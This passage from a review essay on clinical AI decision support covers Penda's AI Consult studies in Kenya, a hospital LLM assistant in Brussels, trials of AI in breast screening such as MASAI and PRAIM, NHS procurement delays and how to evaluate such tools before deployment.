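Some of the gain may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The physicians who rated the visits saw only what clinicians had written. If a clinician asked about a patient's allergies but didn't record the answer, a rater could think the clinician hadn't asked. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The longer notes are most likely to have inflated the improvement in history-taking, but they could have affected the other ratings too. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained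 errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. Visits in which the model ran only a few times took about as long in both groups, so clinicians seem to have spent most of the extra time responding to its advice. That time may be worthwhile, but a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need more than an extra hour if each visit took 3.4 minutes longer. Some clinicians also complained about how much documentation the tool required and about red alerts for treatments they had good reason to give.

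Nevertheless, every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care. Only 63% of the clinicians with the tool replied, though, and the more enthusiastic ones may have been more likely to do so.

### The randomised trial in Kenya

A trial to test whether patients benefited followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the automatic version of AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, research assistants enrolled nearly 10,000 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

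Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but chance could explain the difference. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, for instance, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

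The researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt a very large benefit but not a modest one. Hospital stays and deaths are even rarer in primary care, so a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in them. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told epocrates that the tool "clearly improves aspects of clinical decision-making" but that turning this into measurable benefits for patients is much harder.

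In a review of 2,000 visits, the panel more often rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The panel was again judging written records. The tool added much less time than in the earlier study, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the language model cost about 4 cents.

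Clinicians often did not fully follow the model's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial had no added incentives for responding to alerts, which may be one reason the effect on patients was small. Another may be that many control clinicians had probably used AI Consult before the trial and learned from it, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

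An average can also hide a few patients who benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She said that on any other day, the child "would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medication. This case makes it plausible that the tool helps some patients, but it doesn't show how many.

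### Room for a better model

OpenAI comes close to the easy conclusion that capability no longer matters when it describes a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. It points out that its models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3, while adoption in health care remained slow. This is a notable concession from a company that sells models, but OpenAI also has an interest in blaming disappointing results on how customers use them.

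The red alerts in the trial support OpenAI's argument up to a point. A perfect model would have made at most 82 more of the 1,000 alerts appropriate. Clinicians did not fully follow the advice in 805 cases, so there was much more to gain from changing how they responded.

But this calculation counts only the alerts the model raised, not any errors it missed. In Korom's study, raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the model last marked the diagnosis green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where it last marked the treatment green. Some of these may have been disagreements between doctors rather than mistakes, but a model that detected even half of them could have prevented many errors without any change to the screen. Clinicians might also respond to alerts more often if fewer were wrong.

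GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. If newer models can give much better advice within three seconds, Penda would no longer have to give up accuracy for speed.

Better models can also help a tool fit into clinical work. MYCIN required a separate typed consultation, whereas AI Consult reads the notes that clinicians are already writing. It can also comment on conditions for which no one has written a rule. Penda's interface was responsible for much of the second version's results, but it would have had little to display without a model that could interpret ordinary clinical notes, so the two explanations overlap.

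### An assistant for finding information

A language-model assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, has kept many of its users. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant, a chatbot that opens inside the patient's record and can search notes, letters and medical literature. It runs on Qwen3-235B, which was not among the very strongest models of its time. The model is open, so the hospital can run it on its own server and keep patients' data inside the building.

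Griot and colleagues first gave the assistant to 28 senior doctors for a month. Eighteen used it daily, and five tried it and stopped. The hospital then offered it to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and 561 (54.6%) came back at least once a week after their first try.

Use was lighter than that suggests. People averaged fewer than 15 conversations each over five months, and someone who first tried the assistant in the final week could count as a weekly user after a single conversation. Still, total use rose during the period, which is a better sign than SHAKED's decline.

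Unlike the second version of AI Consult, the assistant does nothing until someone opens it, so its success shows that tools that wait for a request don't always fail. The reason may be what people ask it to do. In the pilot, 29.5% of conversations began with a request for a summary and 29.2% with a search for a particular fact, such as an old test result. Another 15.1% were about writing notes. After the assistant became available throughout the hospital, people still used it mostly to look up information or prepare summaries. Doctors know they need help when they can't find a test result, but they often don't realize it when they have made the wrong diagnosis. Emergency doctors at the hospital spent an average of 20 minutes per patient preparing for consultations, so a quick summary saved them time on work they already had to do.

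About a quarter of the pilot conversations were about possible diagnoses. In one, a doctor asked why a patient's oxygen level had fallen, and the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. But most of the assistant's work is not what a decision tool does, so its popularity is weak evidence that doctors would welcome a machine's opinion about treatment. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time savings or patients' outcomes, so although people returned to the assistant, we don't know whether it made their work faster or safer.

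### Testing the model and the interface separately

People who emphasise a tool's fit with clinical work correctly predicted that doctors would stop using an accurate tool like SHAKED, and that Penda could get better results without switching models. Those who emphasise accuracy can reply that none of these studies compared a weaker model with a stronger one in the same clinic. SHAKED, AI Consult and the Belgian assistant differ in their models, users and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much any one difference matters.

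A trial with four groups of clinicians could test whether a more capable model would solve the problem. Two groups would have an older model, such as GPT-4o, and two would have one of the strongest models of 2026. In each pair, one group would get advice only when they pressed a button, and the other would get automatic alerts. All four groups would receive the same training and coaching. A fifth group could work without a tool.

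If inaccuracy is the main problem, both groups with the stronger model should make fewer errors, however the advice arrives. If poor fit with clinical work is the main problem, both groups with automatic alerts should do better, whichever model they have. The stronger model might also help only when its advice appears automatically, in which case hospitals would need to improve both the model and how it delivers advice. Researchers would have to measure staff time as well as errors, and observe some visits directly so that they did not mistake longer notes for better care.

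Penda would be a good place to try this because AI Consult can run on any general language model. Errors there are also common enough that a trial wouldn't need 100,000 patients to detect a difference in error rates. The researchers would need to match the models' response times, though, because a model that took a minute to answer might do badly only because the patient had already left for the pharmacy.

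## Should a tool fit the routine or change it?

Yang and colleagues designed the heart-pump slides so that the team's meeting could go on as before. Many designers share that aim, because staff have less reason to reject a tool that doesn't change their work. Others argue that such a tool is bound to disappoint, because a radiologist who still reads every scan in full only gets something extra to look at. They think a hospital benefits when it uses the tool to drop or rearrange some of the old steps, so improvement requires some disruption.

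Breast screening is the best test of this disagreement because clinics have tried both fitting a tool to the routine and changing the routine. Women without symptoms have regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, which radiologists check for signs of cancer. In most American clinics, one radiologist reads each mammogram, while in many European programmes two read it independently. If something looks suspicious, the clinic may recall the woman for more tests, sometimes including a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a tissue sample. In the studies below, screening found cancer in about 4 to 7 of every 1,000 women, and most recalls were false alarms.

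### Software that marked suspicious areas

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. It marked suspicious areas on the image, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed follow-up. Nothing else about the job had to change. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

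Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American clinics, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. With the software, those seven clinics recalled 32% more women, and 20% more women had a biopsy, according to the US National Institutes of Health news release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). But they found cancer at almost the same rate, 4.15 cases per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after. For each cancer the software marked, a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks.

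The clinics in Fenton's study had not used the software for long, so their radiologists might still have been learning to ignore the false marks. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, and many more mammograms (495,818 read with the software and 129,807 without it). Recalls were no longer higher with the software (8.7% of mammograms, against 9.1% without it), but radiologists still found no more cancers with it (4.1 per 1,000 mammograms either way). Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

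The software may even have caused radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible growth if the software had not marked it, which would be a form of automation bias. They advise caution about the difference in sensitivity because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used the software more for difficult images.

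By 2012, radiologists in the registries Lehman studied were using the software for 83% of screening mammograms. It had become part of the routine without measurable benefit, at a cost of more than $400 million a year. Wide and lasting use is therefore poor evidence that a tool helps, especially when insurers pay clinics extra for using it.

### Replacing the second radiologist

English researchers instead tried the same kind of software in place of a second radiologist. Screening programmes use two radiologists because two find more small cancers than one. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one radiologist with the software could match two without it. Most of the women had their mammograms read both ways. Of 227 cancers, the two radiologists found 199 and the single radiologist with software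 found 198. The single radiologist recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the pair.

For every 1,000 women, the new arrangement would mean 1,000 fewer readings and five more recalls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how scarce radiologists are, how much the extra recalls cost, and how much anxiety they cause. The single radiologist may also have spent longer on each image because of the marks. But the trial suggests that even fairly poor software can be worth having if it lets a clinic drop another task.

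Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which used newer software, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, the highest risk.

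AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a rise of 29%. Sánchez summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found slightly more recalls with AI (2.2% against 2.0%) but a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

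### Did the extra cancers matter?

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman with one of these goes through treatment she didn't need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. The MASAI researchers therefore chose a different main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers early, there should be fewer interval cancers.

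*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 in total. The difference could be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show only that the rate would not rise by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

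Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 rather than because interval cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, the radiologists would still have found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and missed 1.76, giving a sensitivity of 78.4%. Every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even if that cancer was harmless.

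The next screening round may have found many of the extra cancers anyway, in which case earlier treatment might still help. The European position paper is hopeful because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38, compared with 48 without it). These signs are encouraging, but it will take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

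Even if AI only kept the number of missed cancers about the same while cutting the reading by 44%, a programme short of radiologists would have good reason to adopt it. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, suggested in comments reported by AJMC that radiologists could turn to other clinical tasks, which "might shorten the waiting times for patients." The trial did not test this, and a hospital could instead employ fewer radiologists.

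### PRAIM and the radiologists who switched screens

A German study called PRAIM changed the routine much less. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer labelled about 57% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, if the radiologist judged the image to be clear, a "safety net" alert showed her where to look again. She could then change or keep her decision. MYCIN's builders had tried much the same order, with the clinician judging first, in their later program, ONCOCIN.

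After adjustment, the clinics found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did, a rise of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Before adjustment, the difference in cancers was smaller (6.4 against 6.0), and recalls were higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4).

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. The mammograms read without AI therefore included more of the suspicious ones, which made a simple comparison unfair to the AI group. The radiologists switched because they met to discuss suspicious mammograms, and marks made in one program did not display properly in the other. For much of the study, the AI viewer also could not enlarge all four of a patient's images at once, a useful feature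 for difficult cases.

This also meant that the safety net was often missing where it could have been most useful. The software would have been ready to raise an alert for 3,140 of the mammograms that nobody read with the AI viewer. Even a tool that required little change from the radiologists had trouble fitting into their routine, because of a zoom button and some marks on a screen.

The alert counts support the finding that the tool helped. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. More than half of the adjusted increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which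 do not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. At least one of the researchers works for Vara, which makes the software.

### Better software or rearranged work?

The software improved greatly between the American studies and MASAI, so comparing them doesn't show that AI helps only when clinics reorganise around it. Radiologists using the older software had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one cancer they would otherwise have missed, on what Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view. In PRAIM, radiologists saw about 11 alerts for each cancer found after an alert. Some of that improvement came from the design, since radiologists saw an alert only if they had judged the image to be clear, but most of it must have come from better software.

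The English trial and PRAIM help separate the two explanations, because the English trial rearranged the work around old software, while PRAIM added new software to double reading.

| | Radiologists read as usual, with software to help | Software replaces some of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Older software | United States: no clear rise in cancers found | England: about as many cancers found with half the readings, but slightly more recalls |
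| Newer software | PRAIM: about 18% more cancers found | MASAI: 29% more cancers found with 44% less reading |

The newer software increased the number of cancers found in both arrangements, while the older software did so in neither. Only rearranging the work reduced the number of readings, and it did so even with the older software. Better software therefore seems to explain the extra cancers found, and the new routine seems to explain the saved labour. So a tool can help find more cancers without changing the routine, but it has to change the routine to save labour.

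This comparison is rough because the studies took place in different countries and decades, some used film and others digital images, and American radiologists usually worked alone. A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested one newer system in both roles. Eisemann and colleagues report that when AI replaced one of the two radiologists, the programme found about 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than with ordinary double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that keeping both radiologists and adding AI as a third reader also did better than double reading. That fits the pattern in the table.

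Giving software more responsibility also makes its errors more serious. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had labelled as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those mammograms, the clinics would have done 57% less reading, recalled 15% fewer women and still found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, but would have missed those 20. The clinics have not tried this, though the calculation comes close to the argument for letting models act alone.

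Thresholds also matter more when scores decide which women get a second reading. If a program like MASAI's starts giving higher scores because a clinic has bought a new X-ray machine, more women will get a second reading and radiologists will save less time. If the scores drift lower, some women will miss a second reading that they needed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation on past British mammograms in which replacing the second radiologist with Google's system reduced reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by 17.7%. But when researchers ran the system on new patients at 12 sites, without using its results in their care, the data differed enough from the old data that they had to reset the threshold.

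### How much time imaging tools save

Mammography has unusually good trials compared with other kinds of imaging. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in ordinary clinical use. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported that tasks took less time with AI, but the difference was statistically significant in only 13. The researchers pooled the studies that were similar enough and found no significant effect on the time taken to read CT scans, carry out colonoscopies or report on scans with suspected bleeding in the skull.

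The evidence was poor. Only one of the 45 non-randomised studies had a low risk of bias, and more than half of all the studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest. The pooled results show that counting favourable studies overstates the benefits of AI, but they combined very few studies that differed widely, so they don't rule out time savings.

People who want to reorganise work can point out that few of these hospitals had done so. AI removed cases from clinicians' workload in only two of the 37 studies that described the new workflow. In 16, the software sorted cases by urgency or sent alerts, and in 13 it gave a second opinion on images that clinicians still read.

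Second opinions from AI had mixed effects on time. In one study, radiologists read chest scans in about five and a half minutes with AI instead of seven. In another, reports on scans with bleeding in the skull took 80 minutes instead of 67. Software saved time more consistently when it did the first draft of a job. In three studies, it outlined organs or tumours on scans for cancer treatment, and a clinician corrected the outlines. The typical time fell from 40 minutes to 28, from 27 to 15 and from 25 to 12. Drawing outlines is slow work that a clinician can easily check, so it may simply be a better task for software than looking for disease.

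Sorting by urgency is harder to judge. In one hospital, scans of outpatients with bleeding in the skull waited an average of 70 minutes with AI, down from more than 11 hours. The shorter wait could matter a great deal to those patients, but moving one scan up the queue delays others, and the radiologist still has to read them all. Wenderott and colleagues found only three studies that calculated how much work AI saved, and none that measured whether the job had become mentally easier or harder.

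### Eighteen months late in England

Even a tool that doesn't change the routine can be disruptive to install. In 2023, NHS England set aside £21 million for AI to help read chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from University College London, followed the programme through interviews, meetings and documents. Hospitals were due to start using the tools in December 2023. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts had working tools, and by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 43 did.

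Managers had expected to sign contracts by November 2023, but the three hospital groups that the researchers studied most closely signed theirs between March and September 2024. Losing bidders questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. Some members of the selection panels did not feel they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart. After the contracts were signed, technicians often had to connect the same product separately to each trust's imaging software. Each trust also had its own forms and meetings for approving the tool as safe. Much of this work fell to radiologists and other staff who were already overworked, though it went faster where there was a project manager.

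Hospitals do most of this work only once, so a slow start doesn't mean the tools were a bad idea. But the way hospitals planned to use them limits how much time they can save. Radiologists had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's, which is a sensible protection against automation bias but means the tool can't shorten the first reading. The programme was meant to relieve pressure on staff, and with this rule any relief would have to come mainly from sorting urgent scans or catching mistakes early. Ramsay and colleagues finished their research too soon to measure this, but *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out plans for a second study that will.

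To make sense of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues used a framework that Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017 to explain why health organisations reject or abandon new technologies, or fail to spread them. It covers the illness, the technology, its value to those who make and use it, the staff and patients who have to adopt it, the organisation, the wider system of rules and funding, and how all of these change over time. Greenhalgh argues that a project with complications in many of these areas will seldom become routine. A tool that changes who does what will usually have more complications than one that adds a mark to a screen, so the framework gives managers a reason to be cautious about reorganising, but they can't use it to judge whether the benefits would be worth the trouble.

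Enrico Coiera, a health informatics researcher, calls this stage the "last mile" of AI, after the costly final stretch of a delivery or telephone network. He argues that developers should build and test a model repeatedly where people will use it, rather than perfect it first and then look for a place to put it. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists switched viewers for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy, and a few days of watching them work would probably have revealed the problem.

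### When to change the routine

Screening mammography suits reorganisation unusually well because radiologists do the same task thousands of times, nearly all the images are normal, and a programme can find out within about two years how many cancers it missed. European programmes also had a second reading that they could cut. An American clinic with one radiologist per mammogram would save nothing by copying MASAI's rule, because it has no second reading to drop. Choosing patients for heart pumps is different because there are few cases, specialists disagree about what a good result would be, and no part of the discussion could obviously be cut. A tool for that kind of decision probably has to fit the existing routine.

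Who ends up with the work also matters. In MASAI, the radiology service that had to learn a new routine also saved time. In Thailand, a specialist no longer had to read dark photographs by email, but nurses spent longer retaking them and patients had to travel. A hospital that measured only specialists' time would have considered both reorganisations a success, so it needs to ask the people who take on extra work, including patients, before deciding the disruption is worthwhile.

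Some changes are also easier to reverse than others. A radiologist in PRAIM could stop using AI by opening different software. A screening programme that follows MASAI's rule could return to double reading if it still had enough radiologists. After five years of 44% less reading, it might not have enough, and those who remained might have lost some of their skill, as may have happened to doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. The programme could reduce this risk by continuing to send a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to two radiologists. That would add back some of the reading, but it would show how many cancers the single readers were missing.

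## Can studies before deployment predict what follows?

The accuracy studies of Google's retinal system did not reveal that nurses would spend hours retaking dark photographs. Some researchers think better studies before deployment would reveal most such problems. Others think that only ordinary care can reveal how people react to a tool, because their reactions depend on real patients, real consequences and weeks of habit. If they are right, a tool is always still being tested when the first patients and staff encounter it.

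### A circular problem

Clinicians would not seriously judge Yang and colleagues' heart-pump slides until randomised trials had validated the model behind them. But to run such a trial, researchers need a way to present the model's forecasts, and no hospital would allow an unproven one to be used in live decisions. Yang and colleagues called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and suspected that it would affect many other tools for high-stakes decisions. They also could test their design only once at each hospital, because the clinicians had no time to look at a revised version.

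A hospital can solve part of this problem by checking a model's accuracy on current patients without showing anyone the forecasts, as the Massachusetts and Boston researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. They didn't need a proven design to do this. Surgeons who had seen a model do well on their own patients would have had less reason to dismiss the slides.

The effect of the slides on a meeting is harder to study. To find out whether surgeons slow down when a forecast contradicts them, researchers have to show them a forecast about a patient they know. Former patients might partly substitute for current ones, but the surgeons would remember how those patients did.

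### One case at a time

In most experiments with decision tools, a clinician reads a case, sees the model's advice and makes a decision, and the researchers record whether she followed the advice and whether she was right. The experiments with radiologists who used CheXpert and with hospital clinicians who received deliberately biased advice both worked this way.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that such experiments often misjudge how useful a tool will be. Their criticism covers some of their own earlier work. The sequence used in these experiments suits a tool that gives a second opinion on a decision the clinician is already making, but many tools do something else.

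An experiment can't test whether an alert will arrive in time to help a doctor, because the researchers choose when it appears. They show the advice just after the case, when the participant has nothing else to do. On a ward, the alert may appear after the doctor has already entered the order it recommends, which makes it useless however accurate it is.

A triage tool changes which patient's scan a radiologist reads first. A study in which participants read one scan at a time has no queue, so it can't measure the time saved for urgent patients or the delay for everyone else. Studies of tools that help with paperwork have a similar problem. The staff who prepared heart-pump meetings wanted the automatic slides for reasons that had little to do with the forecast, and an experiment that measured only whether surgeons followed the forecast would have missed this.

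Sivaraman and colleagues also object to how experiments score second opinions. A doctor may follow part of the advice, and even a wrong diagnosis may prompt her to order a test that leads to the right one. If this happens often, experiments exaggerate the harm from bad advice. But the paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. The extra test could also waste time or delay the right treatment.

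Sivaraman and colleagues would keep experiments but make them more like clinical work. For example, radiologists could write their findings in free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. Researchers could also measure what clinicians do after the decision. An earlier project by the group offers some evidence that early studies can be useful. The researchers showed intensive care clinicians treatment recommendations from a working model trained on real data. The recommendations were so far from what the clinicians expected that the researchers turned to other uses for AI. They learned this without installing anything in a hospital, although the study could not have measured how much work a more welcome tool would create.

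### Helping doctors reason

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025), Sokol, Fackler and Vogt argue that the trouble starts earlier, with what developers design a model to do. They object that most "decision support" gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own, and would prefer tools that help doctors think through a case.

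Sokol and colleagues' main example is sepsis in children, which is hard to recognise and differs from sepsis in adults. Suppose two children have identical readings at noon, but one is getting worse and the other is recovering. A model that uses only the noon readings will give them the same risk, although one may soon need intensive care and the other may be ready to go home. Sokol and colleagues propose that the tool project how each child's condition might develop under different treatments. If a test result was missing, the tool could show what to expect if the test came back positive or negative. It could also point out evidence that doesn't fit the doctor's first diagnosis, since doctors often settle on one too soon.

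A tool that presents a set of possible futures would be difficult to assess before deployment because its output, unlike a diagnosis, has no single correct answer. Researchers would have to find out whether doctors reasoned better with it and had time to read it. A doctor treating a rapidly deteriorating child might well prefer one number. Sokol and colleagues did not build or test such a tool, so there is no evidence yet that it would disrupt work less than an ordinary forecast.

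### Few studies in realistic settings

There is little evidence on how well early studies predict later problems, partly because few researchers test tools in realistic conditions. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues collected 405 papers on clinical decision tools, of which 164 evaluated a particular algorithm. Only 70 of those tested people and the algorithm together in something like a real workplace, and only 31 of the 70 used new cases rather than past ones.

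The true share is probably lower, because Wilson and colleagues searched specifically for realistic studies. They also chose many papers by hand, so their figures don't represent the whole field. In about 60 of the 70 realistic studies, one person worked with one algorithm. Such a study would leave out the phone calls between departments at Duke or the seating order in a heart-pump meeting.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled clinical decision support systems in preadmission testing* (Chinn, Nemeh and Chinn, 2026) reviewed 56 reports on tools for assessing patients before surgery. It found that most of the tools were still at an early stage, tested on past records from a single centre, and that developers had rarely made them part of the clinic's workflow.

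### Watching the work before building anything

An invented example can show which problems each kind of study would reveal. Suppose a hospital with 12 surgical wards wants a tool that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to a day ahead. Some common painkillers can harm the kidneys, so a warning could prompt a doctor to stop one. The tool did well on past records, and the hospital plans to send the alerts to ward nurses.

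A researcher who spends two weeks on the wards notices that the surgeons change prescriptions during their 8:00 round and operate for the rest of the day. The nurses can't stop a painkiller without a doctor's order. The plan would therefore have sent the alerts to nurses who could not act on them, often when the surgeons were hard to reach, a problem that no accuracy study would have revealed.

Observation can also uncover knowledge that staff can't easily put into words. Sokol and colleagues describe research on nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised babies with life-threatening infections before seeing any blood test results, but could not explain how. Researchers went through individual incidents with the nurses and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some of these signs were the opposite of those in adults, so a developer who relied on textbooks about adults might have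 left them out of a model or misinterpreted them.

A researcher who studies surgical wards before a tool exists can't observe how people will react to it, and learns nothing about the model's accuracy.

### Choosing the problem with the staff

Next, the team asks the surgeons and nurses what they would do after a warning. They say they would change nothing for many of the flagged patients, who are already getting fluids and are not taking a harmful drug. The team decides to send alerts only for patients taking a drug that a doctor could stop.

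Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, give a similar example. A model predicts that an intensive care patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The team examines her and she looks well. They are already monitoring her closely and there is no treatment they should start early, so the prediction is of no use to them, even if the model is nearly always right.

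They also warn against problems that are too easy or too hard. Clinicians can usually tell from an X-ray within minutes whether a breathing tube is in the wrong place, so an alert would mostly give them one more thing to check. Recommending ventilator settings to reduce deaths within 90 days is too hard, because the right settings depend on many things that the records leave out, and nobody could tell at the bedside whether a recommendation had been good.

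Vinnakota and colleagues suggest finding problems of suitable difficulty by giving clinicians sample cases and asking how uncertain they feel. This would not have worked well with the heart-pump doctors, who felt sure about most of their patients. Staff can explain which warnings they could act on, but they are less likely to identify decisions they don't know they are getting wrong. Vinnakota and colleagues have turned their questions into a checklist but have not tested whether teams that use it build better tools.

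### Silent running on live data

The hospital then connects the model to its live records for two months, hiding the output from staff, and discovers a timing problem. Nurses take blood at 6:00 and the laboratory reports the results at 9:00, but the old records list those results under 6:00. In the retrospective study, the model therefore seemed to give its warning two hours before the surgeons' round, but with live data the warning comes an hour after the round starts.

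Sokol and colleagues say developers commonly assume that a test result is available as soon as someone takes the sample. The model then relies on results that a hospital won't yet have when it uses the model in practice.

Silent running can also reveal unnecessary alerts. The researchers compare the time of each correct warning with the time a doctor stopped the painkiller. If doctors had already stopped it in 40 of 100 cases, at most 60 of the warnings could have helped. The researchers also count alerts as well as patients, and find that the tool would produce 36 alerts a day across the 12 wards, six of them correct.

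The hospital can fix some of these problems before anyone sees an alert. It might raise the threshold or arrange earlier blood tests. In this case, it decides to send the 9:00 alerts to a pharmacist, who can contact a doctor.

As Wilson and colleagues point out, silent running still does not test how people and the model work together. Two months of data may also be unrepresentative. A silent run that ended in February 2020 would not have predicted the jump in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived.

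### A small pilot

The hospital now tries the alerts on two wards for eight weeks. Someone with the authority to switch the tool off checks the records every day for patients who may have come to harm.

The two wards together get about six alerts a day. The pharmacist spends ten minutes on each, reading the chart and finding a doctor who isn't in the operating theatre. Surgeons also start to doubt the alerts and ask for a second blood test before they will stop a painkiller, so nurses have to take more blood. Nobody had planned for this, and the earlier studies could not have revealed it because the surgeons had not yet received any alerts. A pilot can also show whether people lose interest, as SHAKED's four-week study did.

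The alerts would take six hours of pharmacist time a day across all 12 wards, compared with an hour in the two-ward pilot, which may seem manageable. Six hours, for 36 alerts, is most of a full-time job. The researchers will learn this from the pilot only if someone times the calls and scales the total up to 12 wards. If the project paid for an extra pharmacist, the ward staff might not notice the problem. Eight weeks on two wards also provides too few patients to tell whether kidney injuries have become less common.

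DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, covers early tests with real patients, the stage between laboratory work and large clinical trials. It addresses how to report these studies rather than how to design them, so a pilot can follow it and still be too short, or take place only on wards where the staff are keen.

### A trial that measures the work

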